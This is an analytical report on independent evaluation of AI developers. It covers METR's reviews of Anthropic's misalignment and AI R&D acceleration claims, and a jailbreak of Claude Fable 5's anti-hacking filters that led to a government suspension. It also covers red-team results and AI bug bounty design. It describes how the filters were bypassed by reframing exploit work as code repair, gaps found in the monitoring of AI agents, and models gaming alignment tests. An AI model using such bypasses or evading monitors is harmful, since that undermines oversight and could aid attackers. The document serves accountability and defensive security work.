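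A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims about why this is unlikely to end in catastrophe, and most of them fall into three groups: its models probably can't do serious harm in secret, they probably have no severe hidden misalignment, and if they do, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. Anthropic is less sure of the third. It calls safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is secretly misaligned in all situations.

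### The same conclusion for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

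The reason affects how long the conclusion will hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, that such a model has a 2% chance of being able to do catastrophic harm in secret, and that the safeguards would then fail 30% of the time. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.06%. If the next model is so capable that the 2% becomes 50%, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1.5%. Good training and safeguards might keep working as models improve, but a company that relies on its models being too weak to do harm has to make its case again with each new model.

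Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Other work by METR found weaknesses in monitoring. In March, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from three weeks of testing at OpenAI with Redwood Research. These exercises showed that the systems had gaps, but not that any model had exploited them.

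Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to block the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company has used such a right to suppress others.

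### A survey with a miscounted answer

The second danger in the report is that AI takes over the research that improves AI. Each model could then help build a better one, and models might improve faster than the company could test them. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and anything weaker. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people at the company used its models.

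METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out what might happen before full automation, when AI could already be speeding up research a great deal.

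METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that came after the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

### Twice the earlier rate of progress

METR then studied the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was helping, according to a METR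 statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
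|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they hoped to.

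Outsiders can check only part of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

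METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. Redactions mattered much less in METR's study of four developers earlier in the year, when it said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

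### What the public version left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

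The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out doubts that were relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is meant to give early warning of AI-driven acceleration. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

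METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones. The filing does not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold in July.

### What the auditors may see and publish

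In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

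*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what its independent evaluators publish, but it can require some redactions. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

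OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which examines models' internals.

| | METR's October review | METR's staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
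|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic could block it | Anthropic cannot block it | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Any part of the review | Certain sensitive material | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if an assessor found a serious flaw in an unreleased model, because the public might not learn of it until after the release.

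Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

An agreed scope makes it easier to protect confidential information, but the important evidence may fall outside that scope, as the fourth Claude break-in fell outside Anthropic's first search.

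### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its government supervisors.

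Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the group that METR split off from and a programme at RAND that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that RAND was expected to pass this money to METR, but admits to having no proof.

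The free access to models seems a minor problem in this case, because METR mostly used it to analyse Anthropic's data. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any single $10 million grant. It could still feel pressure if much of the money came from the small set of funders that supports many AI evaluators.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is harder to dismiss as a concern. METR has published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome, which is evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company. But those findings concerned Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and wording, and METR accepted the main conclusion each time. An honest auditor would do that if the risk was low, but an auditor anxious to keep its access might do the same. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which kind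 of auditor METR is. After a pilot review in 2025, METR said that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also says it can't publish some information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. That would add staff and make the results less dependent on one group's social ties, but Anthropic would still choose its own auditors.

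Developers also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may simply have learned to game it. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence, because safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

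In its November assessment, published six weeks later, METR asked readers to rely on its judgement for much of the most important evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the full report without giving it to competitors.

### Findings that required inside access

Academics and amateurs could not have compared the two versions of the August report or seen the withheld examples of weak monitoring. They would also have needed the developers' permission to attack the internal monitoring systems.

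The acceleration estimate depended less on confidential information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders therefore had a figure close to METR's, but they had to take the company's word for it. Someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. METR could check the data behind the figure and study the causes.

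METR's autumn reviews covered two of the three dangers in Anthropic's report and left out chemical and biological weapons. Its estimate of the speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, so it is a poor guide to progress on open-ended research, where success is harder to score. The reviews dealt only with catastrophes, so METR's staff had no reason, however much access they had, to test whether Claude flatters its users or gives unsafe answers in Yoruba.

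## Claude Fable 5: the outside jailbreak report that took a model offline

METR's reviews led to arguments about evidence and wording. In June 2026, a much narrower report by Amazon researchers led to two of Anthropic's models being taken offline, about a day after Amazon brought it to the US government. The researchers had found a way around the filters that stop Claude Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this was dangerous.

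Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 runs without the filters against hacking, and only selected organisations can use it. Fable 5 is for the general public, and when its filters flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

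### Testing before the release

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the main tests, most of which required testers to get the model to carry out hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The outside testers included the companies Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE.

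| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short, mostly simple tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then parts of longer attacks |
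| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two efforts of about five days each | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, but found no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not stated | Completed no task, but found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final filters | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

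Bounty hunters spent most of their effort on Opus 4.8 with a close copy of the filters. The private bounty used Fable 5 itself and produced no successes, but 2,000 submissions are too few to show much. At the public bounty's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 attempts would produce none 96% of the time. Bounty hunters also had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back a step after the filters blocked them.

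AISI and the unnamed partner got opposite results on single questions. The partner used public jailbreaks, while AISI developed its own within hours. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between old and new attacks when they tested twelve published defences. AISI was still trying to extend its jailbreak to complete attacks when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that it had had little time to test and that its results did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compared with those of other models.

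Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, so it had already disclosed that skilled testers could get past the filters. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Soon after, Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who had joined Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives.

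SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic said that Pliny had only persuaded the model not to refuse, which does not turn off the separate filters. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. This is plausible, since Opus 4.8 normally answers requests that trigger a filter. But the denial relies on Anthropic's own examination of the screenshots and its own view of what counts as meaningful help.

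Anthropic privately sent the Amazon researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties and now runs Luta Security. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

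On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called government officials about the report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. It was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic what it had found.

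Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

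### Why the filters block harmless requests

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the filters block on purpose.

Suppose a filter gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Ordinary programming questions score below 30, and dangerous requests score at least 60. Requests in between, such as asking for a security check of one's own code, are probably harmless. A filter that blocks only scores of 60 and above will not block honest users. But if someone finds a way of rewording any request that lowers its score by 10 points, a dangerous request that scored 65 will score 55 and get through.

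Now suppose the filter blocks everything from 30 upwards. The same rewording lets through requests that used to score between 30 and 39, which are probably harmless. The reworded dangerous request still scores 55, so the filter blocks it. To get it through, an attacker would need a trick that lowers its original score by more than 35 points.

A jailbreak can therefore get a request past a filter that was set to block it and still give an attacker nothing of value. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. But a rewording doesn't lower every request's score by the same amount. It might take 10 points off a harmless request and 40 off a dangerous one, so someone has to test what else a jailbreak can unlock.

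After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the filters should block. The filters should let people repair simple or already identified flaws. Finding flaws that other models can find is "low-risk dual use", which the filters often block as part of the margin. Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, and so is writing code to exploit a flaw. It may be hard to tell in advance whether code contains an easy flaw or a hard one, which is a reason to have a wide margin.

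By this list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless or low-risk. The exploit demonstration fits that description less well, because Anthropic does intend to stop the model from writing exploits.

The filters' safety margin also blocks some requests from honest users. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the filters triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

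In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the trade-off. He argues that without such cautious filters, the public would have had to use Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time, and still would not have got an unfiltered Mythos. The argument is good for people who use the model for general work, but weaker for security staff, whose requests trip the filters far more often than average.

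### What weaker models could do

After the order, Anthropic gave other models the same code. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no added capability. Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In her view, their request was the kind defenders make every day when they find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She thought no one could remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at defence.

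Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding flaws and exploiting them but "not uniquely good". The signatories had used AI for this work themselves, but Moussouris says they had not read Amazon's report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and Anthropic had asked for her opinion.

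A request that defenders need to make can still be unsafe. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws in other people's software.

The researchers used code with known or planted flaws, which makes it easy to check whether a model has found them. If weaker models can find the same flaws, those particular results were not dangerous. But Anthropic's comparison can't show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same technique on code with flaws that only a model of its class could detect. By Anthropic's own list, success on that code would have been a serious failure of the filters. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account of the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

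### Why the government acted

The order did not explain the national security concern, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it complied. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak the model if American researchers could. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. The official said any model at or above that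 level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could prepare its own security systems.

Officials had some good reasons to worry on that Friday. Anthropic described the model as exceptionally good at hacking. The warning came from one of Anthropic's major investors, which had money to lose, and several other companies had called as well. Nobody could determine within a day whether the technique would work on harder targets. Anthropic could restore a suspended model within weeks, but the damage from a major cyberattack might last much longer.

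This is a reasonable case for pausing Fable 5 for a few days while experts tested the technique, but a weaker case for the order the government issued. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no anti-hacking filters to bypass, and so it took that model away from organisations using it to secure important software. The official's argument about Mythos-level models is about what they can do, so it would apply even if nobody had found a jailbreak. Yet a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

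Politics may have played a part. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris worsened tensions because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about its motives. He supported restrictions on some AI exports in principle, but wanted Congress to set clear rules. This evidence about motives is weak because it comes from an unnamed source and a political opponent, and the security concern could have been sincere even if relations were bad.

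### The return and the cost of the fix

On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic had promised, among other things, to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

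Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says the answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies only to that one known technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defenders now get a weaker model for everyday work, while attackers can use foreign models and models with public weights.

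When the new filter blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's check. The fix therefore does little to stop people from finding flaws of that kind. The fix would matter more if someone could have extended the technique to flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. Anthropic later loosened this part of its filters, and says in the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, that it allows people to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

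When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report suspected hacking jailbreaks of the model. It promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In its July description of the filters, Anthropic invites submissions to the programme but gives no results.

The programme was probably going to receive plenty of reports. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, which runs a separate bug bounty for AI models, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks for the model. 0DIN tests each new model against every technique that has worked before. The number alone doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreaks were, because a single jailbreak that got past the safety margin could matter more than eleven that only reached into it.

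### What the earlier tests missed

One argument that the testers missed a dangerous flaw is that it was easy to exploit. Experts had spent thousands of hours attacking the model and found a few narrow jailbreaks, some of which took days of work. Amazon's researchers got past a refusal by describing the task differently. Other people could easily discover such a simple method, and a criminal would have had no reason to report it or to stop at flaws that were already public.

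The published evidence fits a minor flaw better. Nobody has shown that the technique produced anything that weaker models could not. The earlier tests would probably not have counted it as a success either. Bounty hunters had to complete an attack, so someone who got the model to repair faulty code would have had nothing to submit. ALICE came closest to finding the flaw when it reported that the filters handled borderline requests inconsistently, which is roughly the weakness that Amazon's researchers found.

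In the academic paper *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 openly harmful requests. The results support the view that the filters were strong against such requests.

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all subjects | 2.72% | 5.76% |
| Attack success rate, cybersecurity | 0.28% | 9.24% |
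| Attempts that got any answer | 56.1% | 91.0% |

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, the strongest attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. A model that blocks many requests will do well on a test that contains only harmful ones. Fable 5 did much worse on misinformation, which its new filters don't cover, and attacks in that category succeeded 21.7% of the time. Franco's results don't bear directly on Amazon's finding, because a request to repair faulty code would not appear on a list of harmful requests.

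AISI's result is the most useful comparison. Its testers got the model to answer questions that were openly about finding and exploiting flaws for an attack, and sometimes to carry out several steps of one. That seems at least as serious as what Amazon reported, although AISI did not say how much the answers would have helped a skilled hacker. Anthropic published AISI's result on the day of the release, and the model stayed online. The government restricted it three days later over Amazon's finding, which was probably less serious.

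The severity of the flaw therefore can't fully explain the order. The difference may lie in who reported the finding, how Anthropic responded, and how officials already felt about the company. No tester was assessing these factors, and more red-teaming would not have predicted them. Anthropic could have prepared in other ways, for instance by agreeing with the government beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a pause, and who would check. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order.

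## Bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic: pay, scope and secrecy

Amazon's researchers found their way around Fable 5's filters outside a bug bounty, and Anthropic mentioned no reward when it later invited reports of such flaws. Most bounties for AI products have a price list. Developers generally pay much more for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts, than for bad behaviour by a model. The main exception is a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

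### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI first offered this bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants described their track record and wrote a 150-word plan, and those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that, starting from a new chat, would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

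OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these prizes but required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, a coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward | Second prize |
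|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000, first winner only | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000, first winner only | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, first winner only; $50,000 from July | None listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

The difficulty depends heavily on the number of questions. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it will work on every question in a set of ten 11% of the time and in a set of five 33% of the time. A prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the real gap between the two sets is probably smaller. Without knowing the number of questions, outsiders can't judge how hard it is to earn the $50,000.

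OpenAI's announcements of the later rounds don't include any results from the earlier ones, such as how many people took part, how long they tried or whether anyone won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won either. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won, because too few good people had applied, or because a successful jailbreak had convinced the company that the bounty was worth more.

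In the first three rounds, OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since publishing it could help someone make a weapon. Publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes would not help an attacker much.

### How Anthropic's bounty differs

Anthropic announced its bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only programme that already paid for safety flaws found in the answers of its public models, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found such flaws in a chatbot.

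OpenAI and Anthropic both choose the participants, and both count a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to $35,000, which is still less than the $50,000 that OpenAI now offers.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company gave bounty hunters unreleased filters so they could find flaws before the public did. OpenAI invited people to attack ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after it had released them. Testing began 12 days after OpenAI announced the bounty for ChatGPT agent and 11 days after it announced the one for GPT-5.

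The companies differ more in what they published. Anthropic's announcements don't mention a non-disclosure agreement, though participants may have signed one. For its early jailbreak-filter bounty, Anthropic reported the number of participants, their estimated hours, the payments and the number of universal jailbreaks. Outsiders can use those figures to question Anthropic's conclusions, but they can't do the same with OpenAI's announcements.

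### What a $25,000 prize is worth to each team

When a prize goes only to the first team to succeed, each team's expected pay can be low even if the prize is large. Suppose 50 equally good teams compete for OpenAI's $25,000 prize, with a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI would pay $7,500 on average (0.3 × $25,000), or $150 per team. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average. If each team worked that long, its expected pay would be $3 an hour, and OpenAI would get 2,500 hours of testing for an average of $7,500.

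Doubling the prize to $50,000 raises each team's expected pay to $300. Keeping the original prize but inviting 100 independent teams raises the chance that someone succeeds from 30% to 51%, but lowers each team's expected pay to $127.50.

Paying only the first winner reduces expected pay more when a jailbreak is easier to find. In the original example, each team has about a 0.7% chance of succeeding, so paying every successful team the full prize would raise each team's expected pay only from $150 to about $178. If each team had a 10% chance, someone would almost certainly win, and each team could expect about $500 under the first-winner rule, compared with $2,500 if every successful team earned the full prize.

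Paying only the first winner also gives teams little reason to report a jailbreak after someone else has won. One report may be enough to fix the flaw, but ten independent reports would show the developer that attackers could probably find it too. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement no longer limits the reward to the first winner, though it doesn't promise to pay everyone who succeeds.

Low expected pay affects who takes part. Specialists who think they have a 10% chance of winning can expect $2,500 on average and may find the work worthwhile. People who enjoy the challenge, want experience or are paid by an employer may also join. Someone who knows biology well but has no record of breaking AI models has less reason to spend a week on it, and may not be selected anyway.

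Participants also have a reason to concentrate on the flaw that wins the prize. A jailbreak that works on four questions out of five might help an attacker, but OpenAI decides how much, if anything, to pay for it. Nobody won the full prize in Anthropic's first jailbreak-filter bounty, but rewards for partial success came to about $20 for each estimated hour of work.

### What security flaws pay

Ordinary security bounties reward many different flaws, so one person's success doesn't end everyone else's chances. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. People found 14 flaws soon after it opened. Fortune (2023) put the average payment at $1,287.50 and most payments between $200 and $300, far below the maximum.

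OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a new maximum bounty of $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added bonuses that can bring the total for an exceptional critical flaw to $172,000. Other critical flaws in its main products can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

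OpenAI's public bounty for AI safety flaws pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn. An exceptional security flaw can earn about 23 times that, and more than three times as much as a universal jailbreak in the biology bounty.

Some of this difference in pay makes sense. One security flaw may expose the data of millions of people, and engineers can often fix it with a specific change to the software. A jailbreak may have many variations, so blocking the reported prompt may achieve little. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could contribute to much worse harm than a data leak, so the difference is hard to justify by the worst possible outcome alone.

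Security researchers can also get public credit. OpenAI (2025) publishes records of technical security flaws and credits the people who report them. Under its own security bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish if they agree on the timing with the company and wait for its written confirmation. It names researchers if they wish and promises not to sue those who follow the rules. By contrast, participants in OpenAI's biology bounty can win money but can't publish the work they do for it.

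### Misbehaviour that the bounties exclude

OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of the company's secrets and ways of evading account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private programmes such as its biology bounty. Google and Microsoft also exclude most cases in which a model simply gives a bad answer.

| Programme | Top standard reward | Misbehaviour it excludes |
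|---|---|---|
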